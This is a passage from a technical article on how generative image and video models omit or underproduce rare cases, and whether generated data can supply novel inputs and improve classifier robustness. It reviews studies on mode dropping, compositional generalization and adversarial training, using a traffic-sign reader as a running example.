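People and cars are fairly common in pictures of churches, but they are hard to draw, and training penalizes a GAN little for leaving them out. A snowy stop sign is rare and may also be hard to draw. The segmentation test would not detect that it was missing, however, because the network gives snowy and clean signs the same label, and Bau and colleagues concentrated on the most common kinds of object. Newer GANs did better on the test. On a measure of the overall mismatch in object areas, where lower is better, an early GAN scored 428.4 on bedrooms and StyleGAN scored 22.6, although StyleGAN still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

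### Precision, recall and the classifier test

Researchers describe a generator's quality by its precision, the share of its output that is plausible, and its recall, the share of real variety it can reproduce. In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, Li and Malik (2018) argue that looking at samples reveals only precision, because a person can tell whether a face looks real but cannot remember enough faces to judge whether some kind of face is missing. Li and Malik worry that years of progress in sample quality may have been achieved partly by sacrificing recall, which hardly anyone measured.

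One way to test both precision and recall is to train a classifier on generated images and test it on real ones. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, called this GAN-train and paired it with GAN-test, which trains the classifier on real images and tests it on generated ones. GAN-test reflects only precision, so a GAN that perfectly reproduced a single training photograph would score very well on it.

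Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the first of these tests to ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard classifier, and tested it on real photographs. A classifier trained on the real data was right 73.09% of the time. One trained on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the period, was right 42.65% of the time, a loss of 30.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives the loss as 27.9%, but the paper's results show that this is the relative fall on a more lenient measure, which accepts the right class anywhere among the classifier's top five answers.)

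The loss of accuracy varied widely between classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. Each of these classes makes up about one in a thousand ImageNet images, fifty times the rate of snowy signs in the sign reader's data.

The usual quality scores did not predict how well a classifier trained on the generated images would perform. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the average features of real and generated images, and lower is better. BigGAN-deep scored 11.78 and a rival model, VQ-VAE-2, scored 38.05, yet the classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images was more accurate, at 54.83%. The Inception Score, where higher is better, was even less reliable. Developers can make a GAN's images look cleaner by restricting its random inputs to values near the middle of their range, but this also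 makes the images less varied. At the tightest setting Ravuri and Vinyals tried, BigGAN-deep scored 339, above the 332 for real photographs, but a classifier trained on its images was right only 5.11% of the time.

Omissions probably account for only part of the 30 points. Shmelkov and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on generated images can also do badly because the images are unrealistic or the GAN confuses one class with another. The test is also too coarse to detect the loss of something as rare as the snowy signs, as are ordinary accuracy tests and direct measures of recall.

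### Whether several generators would fill each other's gaps

If one generator leaves out snowy signs, another might not. If five generators each have a 50% chance of missing them, and their gaps are independent, all five will miss them about 3% of the time. But if all five miss them for the same reason, using five is no better than using one.

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) separately trained many GANs with the same design and data but different random starting points. They then trained classifiers to tell real images from the output of some of these GANs, and tested them on the output of others. For small GANs that generated handwritten digits, classifiers trained on two generators recognized the output of unseen ones almost perfectly. For StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces, the classifiers needed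 more training generators. Pathak and Dufour settled on 15, which made the classifiers extremely accurate on unseen generators.

The team also trained new StyleGAN2 generators to fool both these classifiers and their own discriminators. The new generators succeeded without losing image quality, but only by replacing the old flaws with different ones, which they again had in common. This happened over several rounds.

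Pathak and Dufour use "knowledge gaps" to mean telltale artifacts that appear across a generator's images rather than omissions, so their experiment is indirect evidence about missing signs. Other results support the same conclusion. Bau and colleagues found that the church GAN, a bedroom GAN of the same design and the bedroom StyleGAN all generated too few people. Arora and Zhang found that a mixture of three DCGANs trained together repeated faces at the same batch size as a single DCGAN, about 400 faces.

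Generators trained on the same data are also short of the same rare cases. Each one has the same 20 snowy signs to learn from and gains the same 0.00002 or so by learning them. A second generator is more likely to help if it learned from different photographs.

### The objective or the way it is optimized

The calculations above blame the GAN objective, and Li and Malik add a further reason to. In practice, most developers train the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of lowering $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, because this gives a stronger signal early on. Li and Malik cite a proof that, with an ideal discriminator, this version minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence minus a bounded quantity. The two directions of the divergence are

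$$\text{reverse: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\log \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right] \qquad \text{forward: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right]$$

The reverse version averages over generated images, so it penalizes a generator heavily for making something implausible and hardly at all for failing to make something real. Dropping the snowy signs adds only about 0.00002 to it. The forward version averages over real images, and it becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to even one kind of real image. Minimizing the forward version amounts to maximum likelihood, the traditional way of training generative models, in which the developer adjusts the model to make the training data as probable as possible. Li and Malik conclude that maximum likelihood effectively rules out mode dropping and that researchers should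 return to it. They also warn that the proofs about GANs assume access to the true distribution. With a finite training set, the reverse divergence isn't defined for a generator that makes continuous variations on its data.

Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, attribute mode drop to randomness in training. A GAN normally draws new random vectors at every step and learns from small batches, which both make the training signal noisy. As the generated images get closer to the real ones, the remaining differences become smaller than the noise. The team took 12,800 images from each of three datasets, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels where necessary, and gave each image a fixed latent vector. They used the common objective with $\log D(G(z))$ throughout.

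To measure omissions, the researchers found the nearest generated image to each of a set of real CIFAR-10 images. With batches of 3,200, the average difference was 4.88 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and 7.39 for the 5% of real images with the poorest matches. With batches of 50, these averages rose to 29.49 and 50.89. With large batches but noise added to the latent vectors, the overall average was 32.16. The same objective therefore led to almost no mode dropping or to a great deal, depending on how noisy the training was.

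This is good evidence that the objective doesn't force a GAN to drop anything. But the noiseless GAN had memorized its training set, and its images were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Yazici and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between covering the training data and producing anything new. The result also fits the theorem of Arora and colleagues well, since the GAN satisfies its discriminator with a support of 12,800 memorized images. The two explanations are compatible, because the objective allows the omissions that noisy training produces. Neither is much help to a developer who wants more snowy signs, because a GAN that copies the 20 in the data produces no new ones.

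Small datasets make the problem worse. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes how GANs trained on few images lose variety or start to copy those images. It also notes that data on manufacturing faults and abnormal medical cases is scarce because they seldom happen.

### Rare cases in diffusion and language models

A diffusion model learns without a discriminator, by removing noise from training images, and its average error includes every snowy sign in the data. This training is closely related to maximum likelihood, so the model should not omit rare cases completely, as a GAN can. The classifier test gives some support for this, since VQ-VAE-2, which is also based on maximum likelihood, beat BigGAN-deep by 12 points.

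However, likelihood training penalizes a model only slightly for underproducing a rare case. If a model generated snowy signs a thousand times too seldom, its average log-likelihood would fall by only about 0.0001 per image. Such models are therefore likely to be able to generate rare cases but to do so less often than those cases occur, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this expectation.

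*GRAFT* (2026) examines a diffusion model that writes text. Across 1,000 samples, the model used common words almost exactly as often as people do, but used rare words less often. Increasing the model from 105 million to 652 million parameters made no difference for the rarest group of words. Across model sizes and all sampling settings, rare words reached at best between 33% and 65% of their human frequency. A standard quality measure for generated text can give a better score to text with this fault, because it relies on GPT-2, an older language model that also gives rare words a low probability.

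GPT-2's output shows that the sampling rule, which chooses the next word, can matter as much as the training. The model produced almost no rare words under one rule and 27% more of them than people do under another.

*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a similar result in language models that generate graphs, which are networks of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule. The study grouped the patterns in the training graphs by frequency and measured the share of each group's weight that lay in patterns the model never produced. That share was between 13% and 22% for rare patterns and at most 0.8% for the others.

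In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) planted odd pictures among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images used to train a diffusion model. The planted pictures came from four other sources, ranging from ordinary photographs to coloured handwritten digits, and each appeared between one and 32 times. Among 100,000 generated images, the team found no near-copies of planted pictures that had appeared fewer than about eight times. Simply replaying the training data would have produced about nine copies of each picture planted only once.

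The model had still learned something from many of these pictures. López Amado and colleagues repeatedly ran a picture through the model at a fixed noise level, feeding each output back in, to see whether the picture survived. Images the model has memorized survive at much higher noise levels than images it hasn't. Of the planted coloured digits that never appeared in the samples, 88.2% survived at unusually high noise levels. According to the team's theory, an isolated picture can remain stored in the model because no similar pictures interfere with it, but how often the model generates it depends on its share of the data.

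The experiment counts near-copies of particular pictures, so it doesn't show how often the model made new digits of the same sort. Ordinary photographs had the same threshold of about eight, which suggests that the count mostly measures copying. The experiment's more useful result is that a picture may still have left a trace in the model even if it doesn't appear in 100,000 samples, and a better way of sampling might recover some of it.

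### Steering a generator towards rare samples

If a diffusion model produces too few rare cases, developers can try to steer it towards them while it removes noise. At each step, the model estimates a direction, $\nabla \log p(x)$, that leads towards more probable images. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) explains why the simplest method, weakening that direction by dividing it by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1, works poorly. For each step, the model has been trained on images with a particular amount of noise. Weakening the direction leaves the partly denoised image unlike those training images, so the model's next estimate is less accurate and the errors build up.

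Other methods, usually called minority guidance, add a separate step that steers generation towards images the model considers improbable. This can also make the images unrealistic. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) tried such guidance on a model that plans paths through a maze. Guidance uncovered more of the workable shortcuts that the model sometimes missed, but it also produced impossible paths. Pulling each path back towards the nearest known good ones during generation reduced this problem. It probably also limits how unusual a path can be, as the step limit did in Poursaeed's search.

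The gains measured so far are modest. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, on plants and animals underrepresented in its training data. Recall was 0.15 with an existing sampling method and 0.18 to 0.19 with the paper's own, while precision rose from 0.70 to as much as 0.76. For rare birds, recall rose from 0.14 to 0.17. At these recall levels, the generated images still missed most of the real variety in these classes.

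Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, object that these methods target images that are rare for the generator but may be common elsewhere, such as a dog on a white background. They use a second network, trained to build broad representations of images, to steer the diffusion model towards images that the network assigns a low probability, such as stealth aircraft.

The older target is more reasonable for hardening a model than this suggests, because a fringe input matters more if it is common in the world. If the company collected its sign images in a dry country, a wet road would be rare for the generator and well worth steering towards. The dog is less useful because a classifier will probably recognize it. Steering by rarity alone ignores the target model's errors, so developers would need to combine it with the searches described earlier. A second network adds knowledge from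 other images, but the diffusion model still has to be able to draw whatever that network steers it towards.

### Retraining on generated images

Small shortages of rare cases grow if developers train each new generator on the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024, and researchers have since disputed how far mixing in real data prevents it.

Rare cases can disappear by chance when each new generator trains on a million images made by the previous one, even if every generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If a kind of sign appears once in the original million images, the first generated million has a 37% chance of containing none. Once it is gone, no later generator can learn it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. The 20 snowy signs have a 3% chance of disappearing within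 ten rounds and a 46% chance within fifty.

Real generators also underproduce rare cases, which is much more damaging. If each generator produces snowy signs at half the rate in its training data, the expected number per million falls from 20 to 10, then to 5, and to below one after five rounds.

Keeping a fixed share of real images in each training set stops the decline, but the level at which it stops depends on that share. If half of each set comes from the original photographs, snowy signs settle at about 13 per million. If only a tenth does, they settle at fewer than 4. If the developers instead keep all earlier images and add a million newly generated ones each round, the rate keeps falling, but slowly, and is still nearly 7 per million after ten rounds. The same halving without any real data would have left 0.02. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether "mixing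 in real data" works because they mean different things by it.

The loop for hardening a target model adds a selection step, which can make rare cases more common. If the sign reader misreads snowy signs twenty times as often as other signs, keeping only its failures raises the ratio of snowy signs to other signs twentyfold. This more than offsets a generator that halves the share of snowy signs, but selection can't help if the generator makes none.

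## Whether a generator can produce what its training data never showed

To help with the temporary sign or the upside-down stop sign on a lorry, a generator has to make a kind of image missing from the sign reader's training data. Training the generator on that same data rules out some fringe inputs, but fewer than it first appears to.

### The argument from information

A generator's output depends only on its training data and random noise, so it carries no information about the world beyond what is in the data. Some fringe inputs depend on information missing from the data, so the generator can produce them only by luck.

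The second step follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the training data and $G$ the generator's output. If the noise has nothing to do with $W$, then

$$I(W;G) \le I(W;D)$$

where $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Suppose a road authority chooses the symbol for its temporary sign after the company has collected its images, and that 1,000 symbols are equally plausible given everything in those images. The data then contains no information about which symbol the authority chose, so the generated images don't either. If the generator draws all 1,000 equally often, one in a thousand of its temporary signs is right, and nothing in the output indicates which one.

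The inequality limits the information in a generator's output without limiting which images can appear. A program that sets every pixel at random can produce any image, although its output contains no information about the world. In practice, it would never draw the sign, because even a black-and-white symbol on a 16 by 16 grid has about $10^{77}$ possible patterns. The chance of producing the sign by luck could therefore be anywhere from one in a thousand to no realistic chance, depending on how far the data narrows down the options. At one in a thousand, the developers could generate every candidate, but they still wouldn't know what any of them meant for a driver.

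Data can also imply things that it doesn't show. Someone who has watched balls roll at one, two and four metres per second can work out what a ball rolling at three would look like. This is consistent with the inequality, because working out the consequences of the data adds no information to it. The argument therefore applies only to inputs that the data neither shows nor implies.

### Information from outside the data

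Most generators in use today have learned from more than their developers' own data, because developers usually start from a model already trained on a large outside collection, as Waymo does for its generated road scenes. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that such a collection may already contain so many parts that new inputs are often closer to new combinations than to new kinds. If the outside collection counts as training data, the argument that a generator cannot produce what its training data never showed still holds, but for fewer inputs.

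A prompt can also supply a combination that the data lacked, such as "a stop sign lying upside down on a lorry". This makes it harder to judge what the generator has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple, where the video model may have learned how things fall or may just be following the prompt. A developer who only needs the picture can ignore the difference, but prompts are less help in finding failures nobody has thought of.

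Video generators pick up regularities that correlate with physics, but they don't enforce its laws. *World Models* (2026), a survey, suggests combining them with simulators, which have those laws programmed in.

The design of a network also contains information. In a translation-equivariant network, shifting the input always shifts the output by the same amount, which builds in the assumption that things look the same wherever they are in the picture. That assumption is mostly true of photographs, and it allows a generator to draw a known sign where no training image had one. Other assumptions can do harm. Treating mirror images as equivalent works for cats but not for turn arrows, because a mirrored left-turn arrow is a right-turn arrow.

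Searching against the target model also adds information, but only about that model. A latent-space search might show that the sign reader fails on tilted signs, but not whether tilted signs are common on real roads or what a sign outside the generator's range looks like.

### New combinations

The data might imply a new combination, since it contains all the parts. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) tested whether generators produce such combinations. They used GANs and variational autoencoders, which learn by compressing images and reconstructing them. The training images showed a disc that varied in size, horizontal and vertical position, and the proportion coloured red. The team included between 10 and 400 of about 2,000 possible combinations in the training data.

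When the training data contained 10 to 20 combinations, the generators reproduced those almost exactly and made hardly any others. When it contained about 100, they made many new ones. Enlarging the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters didn't change this, and neither did halving or doubling the number of images.

In a second test, the images showed pairs of objects, and one pair of shapes appeared in only a quarter of the possible colours. When the training set had enough variety, the generator drew that pair in all the other colours too, but the pair made up about the same share of the generated images as of the training images. A generator can therefore show a rare object in new settings and still produce that object only rarely.

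Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, followed a diffusion model as it learned to combine three concepts: shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The 5,000 training images showed only four of the eight combinations, a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one respect. The model first learned to draw the combinations it was trained on. At around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw combinations that differ from a training example in one respect. At around the 40th pass, it quite suddenly began to draw the small blue triangle, which differs from the nearest training examples in two respects.

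Okawa and colleagues explain the delay by noting that every concept has to be right at the same time. If a model needs $n$ separate abilities and has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one at any step, the probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a single ability has a 64% chance of being in place after 20 steps, but three abilities have only a 26% chance of all being in place. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the model learns each ability independently and never loses it. Still, it suggests that developers who stop training as soon as the ordinary images look good may do so before the model can produce new combinations.

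Moving scenes give similar results. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion models on simulated videos in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. Choosing four objects from eight types gives 70 combinations, and the team kept ten of them for testing. People judged whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

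| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on 60 combinations produced implausible videos for 24% of the new ones. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so training sets with more combinations also had more data.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models on simple shapes in different colours. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they kept the total number of images fixed and varied how many of the possible shape-colour pairings appeared. More pairings raised accuracy on the missing ones, even though each pairing then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same pairings gave no consistent gain. When each shape appeared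 in two colours on average, the models drew about 40% of the missing pairings correctly. With six or more colours per shape, they drew all of them correctly.

These results are encouraging for cases like the sign on the lorry, but success depends on the parts having varied independently in training. When the only small shapes in Okawa's training set were triangles, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Adding the missing combinations in a later round of training did not fix this, and in some cases the model forgot what it had already learned. Kang and colleagues trained a video model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing a blue ball. The ball immediately turned into a square. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, the model matched colour and ignored shape.

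Vague or incomplete training labels also make a generator worse at producing new combinations. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) randomly left out each part of the description 10% of the time during training, and the generator then failed to produce several new combinations. Replacing exact values with broad words, such as "red" for a precise hue, also made the results less reliable. Photo captions are usually vague and incomplete, so experiments with perfectly labelled shapes probably overstate how well a generator would do with road scenes.

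Farid and colleagues also found that models predicting continuous values combined concepts much better than a model that builds images from a fixed vocabulary of pieces. Okawa's results came only from diffusion models, so they may not apply to other types of generator.

### Values between and beyond the training examples

A generator may also have to produce, for example, a size, speed or number of objects that no training image shows. Producing a value between those in the training data is interpolation, and producing one outside their range is extrapolation.

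Zhao's generators interpolated by default. When every disc in training was either 30% or 40% red, the generators most often produced discs that were 35% red. They also went slightly outside the training range, producing between four and nine dots after training only on images of six. These outputs are new, but they reflect imprecision in the generator, which would produce seven dots whether or not scenes with seven dots ever occur.

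Kang and colleagues measured the difference between interpolation and extrapolation more precisely, using videos of a ball moving at constant speed. Their models were given three frames and generated the rest. Within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters had a speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured on perfect videos. For sizes and speeds outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a mid-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

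When the team removed a band of middle speeds from the training data, the model could fill a narrow gap but not a wide one. With a wide gap, a ball that started at medium speed drifted towards one of the faster or slower speeds in the training data. For collisions between two balls, the model did well on missing pairs of speeds that were surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs that lay outside those examples.

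In newer experiments, Sethi and colleagues found that models could generate sizes slightly beyond their training range. They trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew intermediate sizes correctly 96.8% of the time and sizes outside the range 51.5% of the time. They were reliable up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27. For position, accuracy fell from 97.4% between training positions to 29.7% well outside them. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not change these limits.

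An unusual value can also make other parts of the image wrong. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32% when the requested position was outside the training range, even though the training data included those shapes. A generator given a very unusual position for a stop sign might therefore draw the wrong sign, and the image would be mislabelled.

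Large pretrained models can have these problems too. Sethi and colleagues tested eight text-to-image models on the same skills. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time.

### New images from local patches

If a diffusion model met its training objective perfectly, it would generate nothing new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with this fact and ask where the new images come from. Let $x$ be a partly denoised image at step $t$, $D$ the set of training images, and $a_t$ a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the noise disappears. The ideal direction in which to move $x$ is

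$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_{y \in D} w_t(y \mid x)\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,y - x\right)$$

where $w_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of the training image $y$. Each training image pulls $x$ towards a dimmed copy of itself, and the most probable one pulls hardest. As $x$ gets closer to that image, the probability rises and the pull gets stronger, until $x$ becomes an exact copy.

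A convolutional network can't compute this direction, because it works out the change at each pixel from a small window around that pixel and applies the same rule everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best that a network can do under these two restrictions. In their solution, the sum runs over small patches from anywhere in any training image and is calculated separately for each pixel. Different parts of the picture become copies of different patches, forming a mosaic that no training image contains.

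Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Under the theory, a generator with windows of 3 by 3 pixels can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel matches the majority of its window. None contains a grey pixel, because every pixel's value must come from a training patch.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving it the same starting noise as trained networks and comparing the resulting images. For the best network on each of four collections of small images, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, the windows are less than about 5 pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

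Most modern generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of an image. For one such model, the median match between the theory's predictions and the model's images fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 achieved by copying the training images. Kamb and Ganguli observed that attention often seems to turn the mosaic into a coherent object. Their theory is therefore good evidence about small convolutional networks, but it only partly explains the models that developers would use to generate road scenes.

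Later work disagrees about why networks use local windows. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Lukoianov and colleagues in which tiny changes to the training images altered which pixels a network relied on. This suggests that the network learns to work locally because nearby pixels in photographs are correlated. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) replies that neither the data nor local windows can explain everything, since some local networks still copy their training images or produce blurs. If the survey is right, the assumption behind the new images comes partly from the data, so the designer contributes less of it.

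Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extended the theory to generators that follow instructions. The models were trained on scenes with one to three objects and were then asked to draw more. A model given the position of every object on a grid could draw up to seven, while one given the same positions as a list could draw no more than three. Bradley found that the successful model drew each part of the picture using only the instructions for nearby positions. She then rebuilt a failed model, whose training labels gave the position of only one object, to work the same way, and it could draw up to nine objects at least some of the time. The training images were the same throughout, so the extra range came from the form of the instructions and the design of the network.

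### Learning the rule behind the cases

Abstracting means learning the rule behind a set of cases and applying it where there was no case. For a ball moving at constant speed $v$, the rule for its position $q$ after a short time $\delta$ is

$$q_{t+\delta} = q_t + v\delta$$

This rule works at any speed. A model could instead find the training speed closest to $v$, call it $v^*$, and use $q_t + v^*\delta$. If the training speeds are close together, $v^*$ is almost equal to $v$ and the two methods make nearly the same predictions. Training therefore does little to favor the rule, and the difference appears only at speeds outside the training range.

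Kang and colleagues concluded that their models behave more like the second method, imitating the closest training case. In one test, they trained a model on videos of fast balls and mirrored copies of those videos. When they gave it the opening frames of a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned round and moved left in the generated video. No rule of motion would produce this, but the model had trained on balls moving left.

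Sethi's models did more than copy their training examples. At every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, their output was closer to the requested size than the nearest training example was. But this ability fails within a few pixels of the range, so it falls well short of a general rule.

Training data may do little to determine what a generator can produce beyond it. In one rotation test, researchers trained ten models of the same design, each from a different random starting point, on arrows pointing in every direction from 45° to 315°. Four models drew the missing directions almost perfectly, three made moderate errors, and three failed badly near 0°. Since the data was the same, whether a model learned the rotation rule depended partly on chance.

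Accuracy also depends on how the input is encoded. These models receive an angle as its sine and cosine, which places 359° next to 0°. Switching to either of two standard encodings that break a number up into waves lowered average accuracy on the missing directions from 68.0% to 26.6% or 38.1%, and accuracy on sizes outside the range from 51.5% to below 10%.

*Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) similarly argues, for video, that how a network extrapolates outside its training range depends on the assumptions built into its architecture. It presents a design that it calls the first video world model to extrapolate learned motion in this way. If that claim holds up, it disproves the idea that video models can't extrapolate at all. It also supports the information argument, because the improvement comes from assumptions the designers chose.

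A video model may have learned something about a physical law even if its videos break that law. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal states of video diffusion models contain a clear signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the generated video is not. Developers might be able to use that signal to choose better samples. *Apple-π* (2026), which tests current video models, found that they do worse when several laws act in sequence than when one acts alone, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

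Abstraction helps only where there is a rule to learn. Motion and perspective follow rules, so a generator could in principle work out how a sign looks from an angle it never saw. But the symbol on a new road sign is partly convention. A generator might learn that warning signs in some country are triangular, but it cannot infer from old signs which symbol the road authority will choose next.

### The three traffic signs

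A generator trained on the sign reader's own images can produce a stop sign half covered in snow, because those images include 20 examples and many of snow on other things. However, it is likely to produce too few snowy signs or none. In Okawa's experiment, a model learned to change colours from about 10 images of a blue shape, but those were 10 images in 5,000, a share one hundred times that of the snowy signs. A broadly pretrained generator has probably learned from many more snowy signs and needs only a prompt to produce one.

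The first generator might be able to draw a stop sign lying upside down on a lorry, but this is far from certain. It depends on how many other objects the training images show upside down and how many different things they show on lorries. If nearly every stop sign in the data stands upright on a post, the generator may draw an upright sign on a post next to the lorry. Even if it can draw the scene, it is very unlikely to do so unprompted. If 1 image in 50 contains a stop sign, 1 object in 1,000 is upside down and 1 in 1,000 is on a lorry, even a generator that combined these perfectly would draw the scene only once in 50 million images.

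A pretrained generator may have trained on similar photographs, and it can take a prompt. A program can write prompts for every combination in a list, so nobody has to think of this particular scene. A list of 200 signs, 8 orientations and 50 places gives 80,000 prompts. Most would describe scenes that no driver will ever meet, and the generator can't reliably identify which. Someone would also have to check the images, since pretrained models don't always draw what the prompt describes. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, when prompted for a panda in an unusual colour, tended to change the background or the lighting instead.

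The first generator can produce the temporary sign only by luck. Broad pretraining helps if another country already uses the sign, or if the outside collection is recent enough to include it. If the authority designed the sign after both collections ended, someone has to tell the developers that it exists and what it means. They can then describe it in a prompt, which may only require the generator to combine familiar shapes and colours in a new way, or give the authority's drawing to a simulator. Either way, they can generate the sign in snow, at dusk or half hidden behind a van, and search those images for ones that the sign reader gets wrong.

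## What training on generated images does for robustness

Much of the evidence that generated images make models more robust comes from a method in which developers sample millions of ordinary images from a generator. Adversarial training, not the generator, then makes each image harder by changing its pixels slightly. On CIFAR-10, this method has raised the best robust accuracy achieved without extra real photographs from about 57% to 74%.

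### From 50,000 photographs to 100 million images

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) first trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. They sampled new images from the generator and labeled them with the classifier. Then they trained a second classifier adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images, much as Rob-GAN does in its final stage.

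Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training because the model has to correctly classify a whole neighbourhood of images around each training image. With only 50,000 photographs, it overfits. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how robust accuracy on test images falls during training while the training loss keeps improving. Cropping or blending the photographs does little to prevent this, and Gowal's team attribute that to the new images being too similar to the originals. A generator can supply many images that differ more from any one photograph, though it can't add information about the world that its training data lacks.

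Training with a million images from a diffusion model raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%. With 100 million, it reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% that an earlier model had achieved with extra real photographs. The same method raised robust accuracy from 56.83% to 60.90% on photographed house numbers, but only from 44.44% to 45.30% on ImageNet.

Even very crude images improved robustness. For each of the ten classes, Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the pixels of its 5,000 photographs and sampled 100,000 images. These are coloured blurs in which a person would struggle to recognize anything. Training on batches of 80% real images and 20% blurs raised a mid-sized network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. Mixtures with 50% to 90% real images all helped.

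BigGAN's images gave 55.99% on the same network, hardly better than the blurs. StyleGAN2 gave 58.17% and the diffusion model 60.73%, although StyleGAN2 had the better Fréchet Inception Distance. To find out why, the team took 10,000 images from each generator and found each one's nearest neighbour among training photographs, test photographs and the other generated images. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each group. For BigGAN, 70% of the images were closest to another generated image, compared with 42% for the diffusion model. BigGAN's images were therefore either too similar to one another or too far from real photographs. Gowal and colleagues warn that their distance measure is rough, but its ranking mostly matches the gains in robustness.

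*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2022) also found that diffusion models helped more than GANs. It proved that the difference between a classifier's robustness on generated images and on real ones is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance measures how far, on average, the generated images of each class would have to move to match the distribution of real ones. Because it is an average, a generator that omits a very rare kind of image can still have a low distance.

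### What the method assumes about coverage

Gowal and colleagues also worked out when training on generated images would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of unlimited capacity, three conditions are enough:

1. The classifier that supplies the labels is right about every realistic image.
2. The generator never produces a slightly altered version of a realistic image that fools this classifier.
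3. The generator has some chance of producing images in every region of the space of realistic images.

The third condition explains how blurs can help, since a Gaussian gives some probability to every possible image. A network of limited capacity can't devote much of that capacity to blurs, so for such a network the paper replaces the last two conditions with a stronger one, that the generator must match the real distribution exactly.

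To test the role of coverage, the researchers treated BigGAN's output as the real world. They trained classifiers on 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images, varied how many of the ten classes the BigGAN images included, and tested on new BigGAN images. Robust accuracy rose as the BigGAN images covered more classes. With all ten included, the largest network beat the smallest by 17.37 percentage points. A large network can therefore learn a good deal from images that make up only 1% of its training data.

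Full coverage is thus an assumption of the theory, and a rise in robust accuracy doesn't show that a generator satisfies it. The classifier that supplied the labels didn't satisfy the first condition, since it classified 95.68% of test images correctly, not all of them. The method tolerates such errors well. Even with a labelling classifier only 74.47% accurate, the largest network reached 59.83% robust accuracy, above the previous record of 57.14%.

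That tolerance is reassuring for common images but could hide errors on rare ones. Suppose the company uses this method for its sign reader, and the labelling classifier mistakes half of all snowy stop signs for speed limit signs. Those wrong labels would affect only one image in 100,000, too few to noticeably change any average. But half the generated examples of snowy stop signs would teach the new model the wrong answer, and adversarial training would make it keep giving that answer even when the pixels change.

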